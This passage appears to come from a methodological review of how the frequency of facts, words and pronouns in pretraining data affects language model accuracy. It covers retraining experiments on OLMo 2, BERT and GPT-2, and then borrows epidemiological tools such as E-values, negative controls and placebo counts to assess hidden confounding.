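Repeating a whole pretraining run takes a lot of compute, so Nadkarni and colleagues repeated short stretches of one. They started from early checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, replaced some of the documents that came next, and trained to the next checkpoint. They kept all the other documents in their original order, so any systematic difference in the result comes from the replacements.

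Their test items were facts from 12 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. They chose facts that the model had only just learned, meaning it had answered wrongly at every earlier checkpoint, answered correctly at this one, and kept answering correctly until step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger one.

To suppress learning, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object with an unrelated document of about the same length. A harsher version replaced every document that mentioned either one. To promote learning, they took facts that the model had originally learned one checkpoint later and moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the object into the earlier stretch. The ranges below cover two stretches of training for each model.

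| Change to the text | Facts targeted | Documents replaced | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents with both names | 62 to 367 | 0.5% to 4.7% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Remove documents with either name | 62 to 362 | 17.3% to 43.7% | 28.2% to 53.4% |
| Add documents with both names | 86 to 371 | 1.3% to 9.9% | 2.5% to 18.3% |

Removing the documents with both names lowered accuracy on the targeted facts in every case, but accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. Removing every document with either name suppressed learning completely. Adding documents with both names raised accuracy, though not to 100%. Accuracy on all the other facts hardly changed. Nadkarni and colleagues trained five times for each result because even runs on identical text differ. They attribute the differences to noise from distributing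 training across graphics processors.

They conclude that co-occurrences in the latest stretch of text encourage learning but do not account for all of it. One likely reason is that each stretch was short. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's first stretch ran from step 2,000 to step 2,150, which is 7% of its training up to that point. If a fact's documents were evenly spread, the model had already trained on 93% of them before the stretch began. Over the four stretches, this share ranged from 75% to 95%. The remaining accuracy is therefore not evidence that models can learn facts without co-occurrences.

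### What else changes with the documents

A page that mentions Ottawa and Canada may also discuss government, winter and hockey, so deleting it removes that text too, and its replacement will discuss other things. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the change in the mix of tokens with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The divergence was at most 0.017 when they removed documents with both names, but between 0.047 and 0.096 when they removed documents with either name.

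The complete suppression is hard to interpret. Text about Ottawa alone or Canada alone may help a model connect the two. But many of the objects are countries and languages, which appear in so many documents that the complete suppression replaced up to half of the training text. The drop may partly reflect the size of that change.

To check the milder version, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents with ones that expressed the same relation but did not contain the targeted pair, such as documents about other capitals. The effect was similar to that of unrelated replacements, so a general loss of text about capitals can't explain the drop. However, the new documents still differ in whatever else the old ones contained about Canada.

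Changing single words avoids most of this problem. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the model has to work out who "she" is. Models did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the profession. The researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned the affected professions, then trained on the edited text. The swaps changed only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens, and the bias fell in both models, for stereotypically male and female professions alike. One of the groups had only 18 sentence pairs, so the evidence there is weak, but a change of topic is very unlikely to explain the result.

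### Facts at a tipping point

Many exam questions contain no pair of names to search for. For three sets of such questions, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by relevance and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. They used two search methods: BM25, which compares keywords, and DPR, which compares vectors representing the question and the document. The table shows accuracy on just-learned questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

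| Questions | Model | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The researchers chose questions that the model had answered correctly at this checkpoint, so its original accuracy on them was 100% by definition. Training again on the same text gave only 78% to 90% (the "original text" column), because the model had got some of the original answers right by luck. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time. Anyone who compared the edited runs with the original run would wrongly attribute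 this drop of 10 to 22 points to the missing documents. Nadkarni and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the edited runs with the repeated runs.

However, the repeated runs still tested only facts that the model had just learned, which aren't typical. The model went from getting each fact wrong to getting it right during the stretch of training that the researchers edited, so a few documents may have made the difference. Deleting the same number of documents would probably affect a fact much less if the model had known it for a long time or was far from learning it.

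For the same reason, the stability of the other facts is weaker evidence than it seems. The 12 relations contain more than 9,000 facts, and most of those outside the targeted group were probably not close to changing. A stronger control would be to delete the documents for only a random half of the just-learned facts and compare the two halves.

The choice of facts also makes the effect much larger than expected from a frequency curve. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, the largest BLOOM model gained about 10 points per tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, losing 7% of a fact's documents should lower scores by about 0.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, replacing the documents retrieved by BM25 from 7% of the training so far lowered scores by 13 to 38 points.

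These figures can be consistent. If a model learns each fact fairly abruptly, but after a different number of documents for each, its average accuracy over thousands of facts will rise gradually. Nadkarni and colleagues selected the facts that were changing at the time. Recent text may also have more effect than older text, as in the OLMo 2 exposure study, where a document's effect faded after the model had trained on it. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the frequency curve but can't confirm its slope.

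### Setting the frequency of a verb

Research on grammar allows a fairer comparison, because two groups have measured a correlation and then run an experiment on the same task. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on Wikipedia and had it choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The section add/adds nothing". They tested it on millions of grammatical but mostly meaningless sentences, so that the subject was the only clue to the right form.

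With unaltered training text, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the right one. But a form that is more frequent than its competitor also tends to be more frequent overall, so the correlation can't separate the effects of relative and overall frequency.

The researchers therefore chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence that contained them, and put back a set number of them. In one set of experiments, each form appeared equally often, from once to 10,000 times, and the error rate fell steadily as the number rose. In another, they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other. Errors on the fixed form increased as the other form became more common, so both absolute and relative frequency affect the error rate.

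Because the same 60 verbs appear at every frequency, their other properties can't explain the trend. The changes affected less than 1% of the training text, and BERT's general accuracy at filling gaps stayed within 0.05 points.

Even so, the experiment and the correlation cover different frequency ranges. The researchers chose verbs whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia, but never set a count above 10,000 in the experiment. The natural differences in frequency between these verbs are therefore almost all above the range tested.

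In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied why "She donated the library the books" sounds wrong although "She gave the library the books" does not. One theory, called *statistical preemption*, is that people learn to avoid the first sentence because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" instead. A rival theory is that frequent use of a verb in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in a new way.

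In 14 language models, the odd form was more surprising when the competing form made up a larger share of the verb's uses. The partial correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the verb's overall frequency, while the correlation with overall frequency was only 0.24 after adjusting for the competing form's share. Guo and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, training the existing model a little further on sentences with altered frequencies. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining.

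Their published regression allows a rough comparison of sizes. Across the models, an increase from 0 to 1 in the usual form's share of a verb's uses was associated with an increase of 3.41 bits per word in the surprisal gap between the odd form and the usual one. Suppose two thirds of a verb's uses are in the usual form. Tripling the number of those uses would raise the share to 86%, and the regression predicts that the gap would then grow by 0.19 × 3.41 = 0.65 bits.

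| Change in the fine-tuning text | Predicted change in the gap | Measured change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form tripled | +0.65 bits | +0.73 bits |
| Both forms equally common | −0.57 bits | −0.43 bits |
| Odd form tripled | −0.91 bits | −0.29 bits |

The predicted and observed effects have the same sign in all three cases and are close in size in the first two. But the regression predicts the largest fall from tripling the odd form, which had the smallest effect. Guo and colleagues expected an asymmetry, because in their theory the established form inhibits the other. They also mention a simpler explanation: GPT-2 had already trained on a corpus in which the usual form was dominant, and a few thousand sentences had to counteract that. The predictions are only approximate, since the starting share is assumed and the regression combines 14 models, most of them much larger than this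 one. Still, a correlation can evidently predict the effect of one change in frequency well and that of another badly.

### Evening out names and matching vocabulary

Researchers can also change the frequencies of many words at once. In natural text, the frequencies of country names follow a *Zipfian* distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. OLMo 2's corpus mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When the natural text mentioned all countries about equally often, Chan and colleagues' small models lost much of their early preference for frequent countries. The researchers also varied the distribution in a second kind of text, a small number of sentences that correctly compared two countries.

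When both kinds of text had a Zipfian distribution, the models first favoured the more frequent country, then whichever position in the question they had come to prefer, and finally the right answer. When both distributions were uniform, the first phase nearly disappeared and the models learned the task earliest.

The first phase weakened partly because of how it was measured. Chan and colleagues predicted each model's choices from the counts in its own training text. When all countries have nearly equal counts, those counts can predict very little, even if the model still favours the same countries for another reason, such as their short names. A better test would use the countries' natural counts to predict the choices of the models trained on uniform text. If the original preference had disappeared, frequency must have caused it.

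The faster learning doesn't have this problem, but evening out the counts also changed the topic, which could still affect it. Chan and colleagues write that no simple solution exists.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the whole vocabulary of a corpus with that of a test. Their measure is the *unigram cross-entropy*:

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

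Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on up to four corpora, and measured the cross-entropy between the word frequencies of each corpus and those of ten tests. The cross-entropy is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus. On each test, models did better when the corpus had a lower cross-entropy with the test. Kim and colleagues call this result associational because the corpora also differ in genre and in how their makers filtered them.

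They then varied the cross-entropy within individual corpora by keeping only the 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests. They trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. For each bit that the cross-entropy fell, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points in DCLM and about 8 points in FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on four other tests showed no consistent trend.

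The correlation between corpora therefore also holds within a corpus, but the slope depends on the corpus and on how researchers choose the documents. In FineWeb-Edu, a different selection method reduced the cross-entropy by 0.12 bits. At 8 points per bit, this should have raised accuracy by about a point, but it added nothing for a 3.33-billion-parameter model. Documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share its subjects and style, and these may produce some of the gain. Kim and colleagues have good evidence that document selection affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that word frequency is the reason.

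### Facts that nobody had written about

Researchers can control a model's exposure to invented facts exactly, because the corpus contains no other mentions of them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, wrote 2,048 such facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They had each fact restated in many different documents, inserted these at chosen rates, and tested the models with new multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was around chance with no exposures and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Many observational studies report a curve of this shape, but here neither fame nor existing coverage can explain it.

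In the main experiments, the researchers divided the facts into 16 groups and gave each group 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages. They then estimated how much an exposure in one language adds to accuracy in the other. For English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the test language for a 360-million-parameter model, and 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

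Liu and colleagues attribute OLMo's right answers about facts that are rare in Arabic text mainly to transfer from English. At a rate of 5.9%, 10,000 English documents would count for as much as about 590 Arabic ones, so transfer could matter for a fact that is very common in English. It could hardly explain right answers about facts that are rare in both languages. But the 5.9% comes from a regression that assumes every exposure adds the same amount, and Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption conflicts with their roughly logarithmic curve.

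Using invented facts removes the confounding by salience, but it also removes any benefit salience has for learning. A model learning a new fact about Paris has already trained on much text about the city, so it may need fewer exposures than for a fact about the invented Cultramive. Real facts also vary more than these invented ones, which simply describe a thing and its attribute. The curve for invented facts therefore shows the effect repetition can have, but the curve for real facts may be steeper or shallower.

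Retraining experiments are also expensive, since each new set of counts normally needs its own training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, avoided this by running ten experiments in a single run. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them, with separate changes for memorisation, reasoning, invented knowledge and other topics. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions. They also devised a test for whether one experiment affects another's outcome, and found the interactions negligible.

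One of the ten reversed the usual design. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model knew some invented facts and adjusted how often they would appear from then on. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. This is a practical way to make a model learn something, but correlating the resulting counts with accuracy would be misleading. If the program set a separate rate for each fact, the hardest facts would get the most exposures, and frequency could seem to reduce accuracy.

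### Direction, shape and size

More exposure to something makes a model more likely to produce it. This holds for facts, verb forms and pronouns, in models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and it is hard to see how confounding could explain the results of so many deliberate changes to the training data. But greater frequency raises accuracy only when the frequent answer is the right one. A common plural verb form caused errors when the singular was correct, and models were faster to learn comparisons between countries when no country was much more common than the others. An observational curve that averages over cases where frequency helps and cases where it hurts can be flat even where frequency strongly affects behaviour.

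The experiments support diminishing returns, at least for accuracy. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted test questions with their answers into the training data and measured how much better the model did on those questions than it would have without them. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point and 144 copies raised it by 19, so the first four added about 0.25 points each and the rest about 0.13. Two frequencies can't establish a logarithmic curve, and exact copies of a question are unlike ordinary text. But together with the results for invented facts, these results suggest that the diminishing returns seen in the correlations are not merely a product of confounding.

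Retraining experiments have not established whether the correlations give the right effect size. Nadkarni and colleagues removed a small part of a fact's exposure and found a large effect on facts that were about to change. Kandpal and colleagues removed nearly all of a fact's exposure, so they measured the difference between the original exposure and almost none. Wei and colleagues set verb counts below the natural range, and Gaber and colleagues used facts with no natural range of counts. None of these results shows how much of the slope of an observational curve would remain if the same facts had different counts.

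### Two slopes from the same facts

A direct comparison would need both slopes for the same facts, in the same model and with the same questions. One way to get them is to take facts with a wide range of natural counts and choose half at random. For that half, researchers would keep a random tenth of the relevant documents, replace the rest with other text, and run the whole pretraining. They could then fit

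$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_{\text{nat}} \log_{10} N_i + \beta_{\text{exp}} \log_{10} k_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the model gets fact $i$ right and 0 otherwise, $N_i$ is the fact's natural count, and $k_i$ is the share of its documents that remain (1 or 0.1). Because $k_i$ is random, $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ estimates the effect of a tenfold change in frequency. $\beta_{\text{nat}}$ also includes the effects of all other differences between common and rare facts. If accuracy rose by 10 points for each tenfold difference in natural count but by only 4 for each tenfold difference in $k_i$, confounding would account for the other 6.

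With 10,000 facts, the standard error of $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ would be at most about 1 point, which is small enough to tell 4 points from 10. If each fact had up to 1,000 documents, the researchers would replace at most 4.5 million documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 4.5 billion tokens, not much more than the 3.7 billion that Bordt and Pawelczyk changed in their run. The experiment could not include facts with millions of documents, because replacing nine tenths of those documents would change the whole corpus.

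The experiment should randomise by subject, because many documents mention several facts about the same subject. The model has to be trained from scratch, since otherwise it would keep the effects of earlier exposures. Swapping the two halves in a second run would give results for each fact at both counts. The corpus also needs accurate annotations. Gottesman and colleagues' annotated Wikipedia would suit a first attempt, because they trained only small models on it, with up to 1 billion parameters.

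Such an experiment could also test the observational methods. Researchers would first publish their estimates from the unaltered corpus, using matching, checkpoint comparisons, or regression with controls for name length and page views. The methods whose estimates came closest to $\beta_{\text{exp}}$ would be the better choice for models that are too expensive to retrain.

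## How much hidden confounding would overturn a result?

Most models are too expensive to retrain, so researchers have to rely on observational estimates and therefore on ignorability, the assumption that no important confounder is missing. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. It grew out of the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

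### From the smoking debate to the E-value

In a study by Hammond and Horn in the 1950s, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more prone to cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by working out how strong such a gene would have to be to explain the difference in risk.

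Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by $b$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a share $p_0$ of non-smokers carry the gene, the risk ratio between the two groups is

$$\frac{1 + p_1(b-1)}{1 + p_0(b-1)}$$

Suppose an exposure has no effect, but a hidden confounder multiplies the risk by $b$ and is present in a fraction $p_1$ of exposed people and $p_0$ of unexposed people. The risk ratio it produces can't exceed the smaller of $b$ and $p_1/p_0$. Fisher suggested that a gene might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. To produce the observed ratio of 10.73, the gene would have to raise the risk of cancer at least 10.73-fold and also be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which made his explanation hard to believe.

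Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them exactly isn't enough. Write $a$ for $p_1/p_0$. The risk ratio is largest when every smoker carries the gene, so that $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 1/a$. Substituting these values gives the *bounding factor*:

$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

Cornfield's argument assumed a single confounder with two levels. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the bound holds for any number of confounders with any number of levels. In the general version, $a$ is the largest ratio, across the confounder's levels, of a level's frequency among treated cases to its frequency among untreated cases. $b$ is the ratio between the outcomes at the confounder's most and least favourable levels. Dividing the observed ratio by $B$ gives the smallest true ratio that such a confounder could leave. If $a$ and $b$ were both 10.73, $B$ would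 be 5.63, and smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced this to one number, the *E-value*. It is the strength that a confounder would need if $a$ and $b$ were equal. Setting $E^2/(2E-1)$ equal to the observed risk ratio $RR$ and solving gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

For smoking and lung cancer, the E-value is 20.95.

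### Easy and hard facts again

In the invented example of easy and hard facts, the model answered 70% of questions about common facts correctly and 35% of those about rare facts. The ratio is 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Researchers who hadn't recorded which facts were easy might find this reassuring, because 3.41 seems a large ratio for a confounder to have with both frequency and accuracy.

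But easiness is strong enough to explain the whole raw ratio. Easy facts make up 80% of the common group and 20% of the rare group, so $a$ is 4. Among rare facts, the model gets 75% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right, so $b$ is 3. The bounding factor is therefore 12/6 = 2, which is large enough to account for the raw ratio. Although $b$ is below the E-value, $a$ is far enough above it to compensate.

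The true ratio in the example is 55/50 = 1.1, so confounding explains most of the raw ratio but not all of it. The bound describes the worst case, in which every common fact is easy, but a fifth of the common facts here are hard. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) likewise notes that a confounder of that strength could explain away a result but would often explain less.

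### What it would take to flatten a real curve

The same calculation gives an E-value of 3.8 for Kandpal and colleagues' trivia results, in which the largest BLOOM model's accuracy was 25% at around 10 relevant documents and about 55% at around 10,000, a ratio of 2.2. The table shows how strongly a hidden confounder would have to affect accuracy to explain this difference, depending on how strongly it is associated with frequency.

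| Ratio with frequency ($a$) | Ratio with accuracy ($b$) needed to remove the whole effect | Ratio with accuracy ($b$) needed to cut 2.2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant to salience, because world-famous subjects may be hundreds of times as common among facts with 10,000 documents as among facts with ten. A confounder distributed that unevenly would need to multiply accuracy by only about 2.2, the observed ratio, to explain the whole association. The E-value of 3.8 therefore makes the curve look more robust to confounding than it is. The right-hand column is more useful than the middle one, because retraining experiments have made a true effect of zero unlikely.

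Critics of the frequency explanation also propose several confounders at once: length, simplicity, salience and topic. The ratio $b$ then compares the most favourable combination with the least favourable, such as a short, simple fact about a famous person and a long, intricate one about an obscure village. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that large ratios are quite plausible when confounders are combined in this way. They advise researchers who know of several strong unmeasured confounders to look for better data. An E-value for a raw frequency curve is therefore weak evidence. It is more informative after adjustment for name length, type of relation and page views, because only the remaining confounding could then overturn the result.

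The E-value also depends on which counts the researcher compares. In Kandpal's data, accuracy rises from 25% to 35% over a single tenfold increase in count, which gives an E-value of only 2.1.

The E-value for the same data also depends on whether a researcher compares the rates of right answers or wrong answers, a problem that is less serious for rare diseases. Suppose a model gets 95% of common facts and 85% of rare facts right. The ratio of right answers is 1.12, with an E-value of 1.5, while the ratio of wrong answers is 3, with an E-value of 5.4. A researcher should report both or choose one in advance.

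Many regressions produce odds ratios. For outcomes with a frequency of 15% or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value. In the easy/hard example, this gives an E-value of 3.6, close to the 3.41 above. Using the odds ratio directly would give 8.1.

An E-value depends on the two rates being compared, so Elazar and colleagues' estimate of an 18.54-point difference for BERT isn't enough to calculate one. If BERT gave the most frequent object 50% of the time and the runner-up 31.46%, the E-value would be 2.6. With rates of 25% and 6.46%, it would be 7.2.

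### Adjusting for a poor measure of the confounder

Researchers who do measure a confounder usually measure it imperfectly. Suppose a classifier labels each fact in the invented example as easy or hard and is right 80% of the time, for common and rare facts alike. Of the 680 common facts that it labels easy, 640 really are. Of the 320 rare facts that it labels easy, only 160 are. Comparing common and rare facts with the same label therefore still compares mostly easy facts with a mixture. The raw gap was 35 points and the true effect is 5:

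| Accuracy of the labels | Gap after adjusting for the label |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 35 points |
| 80% | 27 points |
| 90% | 19 points |
| 95% | 13 points |
| 100% | 5 points |

Even labels that are 95% accurate leave more than a quarter of the confounding in place. The remaining confounding steepens the curve, while random errors in the corpus count flatten it, and a study may well have both problems. If the estimated effect keeps shrinking as the measure of the confounder improves, a perfect measure would probably shrink it further.

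*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews studies that measure confounders from text, such as people's occupations from their social media posts. Many use a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of these groups. A corpus study could use one to adjust for topic. But if the model puts French football and village chess clubs under "sport", adjusting for its topics leaves most of the difference between them. Page views are also an imperfect measure of salience, so adjusting for them would leave some differences in salience too.

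Narrower topics make it harder to find both common and rare facts within the same topic, so a finer topic model isn't always better. Text from the pretraining corpus may also reflect mediators, such as variety of wording. Keith and colleagues point out that the choice of text representation and its settings can change the estimate, and that the true effect is usually not known, so the estimate can't be checked against it. They recommend reporting how the estimate varies with these choices and having people inspect the matched items. Researchers can sometimes correct for a classifier's errors when they know its error rates, but how to do this for other text representations is still an open problem.

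### Outcomes that frequency should not affect

A *negative control* tests for confounding by looking for an association where there should be no effect. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the treatment must not affect the control outcome, but the same confounders must affect both it and the outcome being studied. If the treatment still predicts the control outcome, something other than the treatment's effect must be responsible.

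One possible check for hidden confounding in corpus studies is the accuracy of an older model. A researcher could count how often a corpus from 2026 mentions facts that first became true that year, such as the winners of elections, and then ask a model whose training text ends in 2024 about those facts. The mentions can't have affected the model's answers, so if it does better on the facts with high counts, those facts must be easier to guess, perhaps because well-known candidates win more often or because the scoring rule favours short names.

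This control would detect confounders that help a model guess, but not those that help it learn more from each mention. A model may need only ten documents to learn a simple fact and a hundred to learn an intricate one, but the older model trained on no documents about either. Finding no correlation in the older model would therefore leave much of the critics' case unanswered. Elazar and colleagues' control with random weights has a similar limitation.

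Bots and colleagues add that a negative control may show no association despite confounding, because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) explains that an association with the control may come from measurement error or selection rather than confounding.

### Counts from text the model has not yet read

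The other kind of negative control replaces the treatment. *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) estimated how pollution affects the number of deaths in the following days. It also included pollution on the day after each death, which can't have caused the death. An increase in ozone of 10 parts per billion was associated with 0.20% more deaths when it came before the death and 0.19% more when it came after. Subtracting the second estimate from the first reduced the estimated effect of ozone to zero. For fine particles, the same subtraction raised the estimate from 0.73% to 1.09%. The subtraction removes the confounding if the hidden confounder is equally related to pollution on both days.

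A *placebo count* applies this idea to checkpoints. Halfway through training, a researcher counts, for each fact, the documents the model has already trained on and those still to come (the future count). A correlation between the future count and accuracy does not by itself show confounding.

That test would nearly always indicate confounding, even where there is none. If developers shuffle the training text, a fact that appears in 1,000 documents will appear in about 500 in each half, give or take 16. Facts with high past counts therefore have high future counts too. Even if repetition were the only cause of accuracy, the future count would predict accuracy almost as well as the past count.

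The future count is informative only after adjusting for the past count. Take all the facts with exactly two documents so far. Some have no more to come and others have six. If the model already does better on the facts with six to come, extra exposure can't be the reason, and salience or simplicity may be. In a regression, this becomes

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 P_i + \beta_2 F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

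where $Y_i$ is the log-probability of the right answer about fact $i$, and $P_i$ and $F_i$ are its past and future counts. Shuffling splits each fact's documents at random, so a hidden trait such as salience can be related to the total, $P_i + F_i$, but not to the split. If that relation is linear, the trait adds the same amount to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the effect of one more document is $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. The pollution study had to assume that the confounder was equally related to both exposures, whereas shuffling justifies the equivalent assumption here.

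The method works best for rare facts. For a fact with about 500 documents in each half, the future count adds almost no information to the past count, so a coefficient near zero would be weak evidence against confounding. Errors in the past count could also make the future count predict accuracy when there is no confounding. For example, if a search misses documents that call Paris "the French capital", the future count helps to predict how many of them the model has already trained on. The test also needs a checkpoint from the first pass through the corpus.

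### What current studies report about their assumptions

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat research on large models as a causal inference problem. The ideal experiment would train many models with and without some change, and they examine what researchers assume when they use cheaper methods instead. One such method is to compare models released by different developers. They write that confounding is likely in these comparisons, but that researchers have largely ignored it and few use methods designed to adjust for it.

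König et al. class Elazar et al.'s matching and Lesci et al.'s difference-in-differences as *single-run designs*, which treat words or documents within one training run as separate cases. Instead of assuming that treated and untreated cases are alike, these designs make weaker assumptions, but they depend more heavily on others. Elazar et al.'s matching, for example, needs both treated and untreated cases at every combination of the measured confounders. All single-run designs also assume that training on one item doesn't affect the model's behaviour on another. König et al. find that researchers have discussed this assumption even less than confounding, and an E-value doesn't account for violations of it.

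The paper doesn't count how many studies state their assumptions, but counts in medicine show that many don't. In a sample of 69 medical papers that did not report E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*). A review cited by Bots and colleagues found that only 4.3% of 184 papers using negative controls explained why the control should share the confounders of the main comparison.

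### Measuring the bias without removing it

An E-value does not reduce the bias in an estimate. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that it is only a transformation of the observed ratio, so it adds no evidence about whether a confounder exists. They defend it because it puts the result on a scale that people can judge, much as a p-value does for chance. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* likewise describes the E-value as a tool for transparency, not a correction.

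A better reply in the frequency debate is that both ratios can be measured. Anyone who attributes the trivia curve to salience must claim that models learn prominent facts at least 2.2 times as often as obscure ones from the same number of documents. Researchers could test this by inserting equal numbers of documents about each kind of fact into a corpus. Without the bound, defenders of the frequency explanation can dismiss any proposed confounder as too weak, while critics can keep proposing new ones.

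Some negative-control methods also correct the estimate, as the subtraction for ozone does. Miao, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects*, combined a future exposure with an earlier outcome and found little bias in any of nine simulated scenarios. But they designed those simulations themselves. With real data, such a correction replaces ignorability with assumptions about the controls that may be just as hard to verify.

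A developer deciding whether to add documents about a subject may need only a lower bound on the effect, after allowing for plausible confounding. If adding the documents would be worth the cost even at that bound, the developer doesn't need to know the exact slope.
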